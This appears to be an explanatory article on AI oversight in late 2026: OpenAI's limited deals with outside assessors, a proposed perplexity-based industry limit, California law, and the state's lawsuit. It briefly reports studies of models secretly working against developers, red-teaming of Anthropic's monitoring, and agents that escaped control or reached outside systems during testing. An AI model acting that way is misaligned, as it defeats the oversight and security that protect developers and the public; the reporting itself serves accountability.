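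OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. They can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs, ITPro reports. The work is narrower than that list suggests:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they speak to |
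| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Covers one run, with less scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access is nothing like an employee's. The assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules, the check that matters most for a gate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of a research team.

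The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, one of them, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why they had to after such a public promise. He is in dispute with the company, but the published terms support his main point.

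OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says the industry has yet to settle on standards for this kind of work. Some of the terms protect the assessors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. These terms are better than those for an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about that evaluation.

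Lack of time may limit the assessors as much as lack of access does. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a person's. Charnock and colleagues cite a longer assessment, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and discovered several new weaknesses.

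Under the reported terms, no assessor can stop a training run or a release. In the game between two companies, assessors could make each company more confident that the other is waiting, but they can penalize a hasty release only by embarrassing the company responsible.

### A limit that every company shares

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November 2026 that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea in an essay on 30 November. They argued that shared standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals, A News reports.

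The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gave the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

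A company can measure perplexity during pretraining, so a limit based on it could stop a model early, before anyone gives it tools. But Pachocki concedes that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer that reached the limit in pretraining could still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning. The other evaluations OpenAI would use alongside perplexity might catch this, but each added measure gives companies more to disagree about.

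The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or the penalty for crossing it. It would also need Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit to agree, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been planning a joint standards body that could provide someone to check the limit by early 2027. Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. If Meta stays out, the others will find it harder to trust that everyone is waiting.

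### What the law can enforce

In September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside assessment. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord. But the accord is voluntary, so companies have no legal obligation to follow it.

Much of what could hold a gate in place has the same weakness:

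| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What happens if a company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Promise | Bad publicity |
| Altman's pledge of employee-like access | Promise, only partly met | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's agreements with assessors | Signed, for limited periods | Depends on each agreement |
| Shared limits based on perplexity | Proposal | Nothing yet |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Law | Fines |
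| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general | Binding | The state can take action |
| California's proposed emergency shutdown power | Proposal | Nothing yet |

Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But each company writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons, so a lawyer might advise a company to weaken a demanding rule rather than break it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far below the $40 million penalty needed in the second version of the game.

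The 2025 agreement with the attorney general was part of the deal that allowed OpenAI to restructure. It requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. This requirement binds OpenAI to hold a review, but not to apply any particular standard for passing it.

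California may go further. Random Lengths News reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for the state to set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and release, and have the power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. He has already signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

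Amodei wants federal law to give the authorities similar powers to block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. His proposals would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Since every developer would have to stop at the same point, no company would have to wait while its competitors continued, at least among American companies. The law would do less about foreign rivals, and officials would need enough expertise to judge the evidence.

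### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and failed to secure and monitor that testing properly. According to the complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks.

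One claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements. If it succeeds, ignoring public assurances about its gates could cost a company money, even when no safety law required them. The other claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it since the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models also reached outside systems during tests, which supports his point about other laboratories, but this is a better reason to investigate more companies than to drop the case against OpenAI.

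The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled.

The other remedies could matter more. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court order could turn some of OpenAI's own gates into legal requirements that its executives couldn't waive. No court has ruled on the claims yet. A case like this can take years, and OpenAI will probably train and release many more models in that time.
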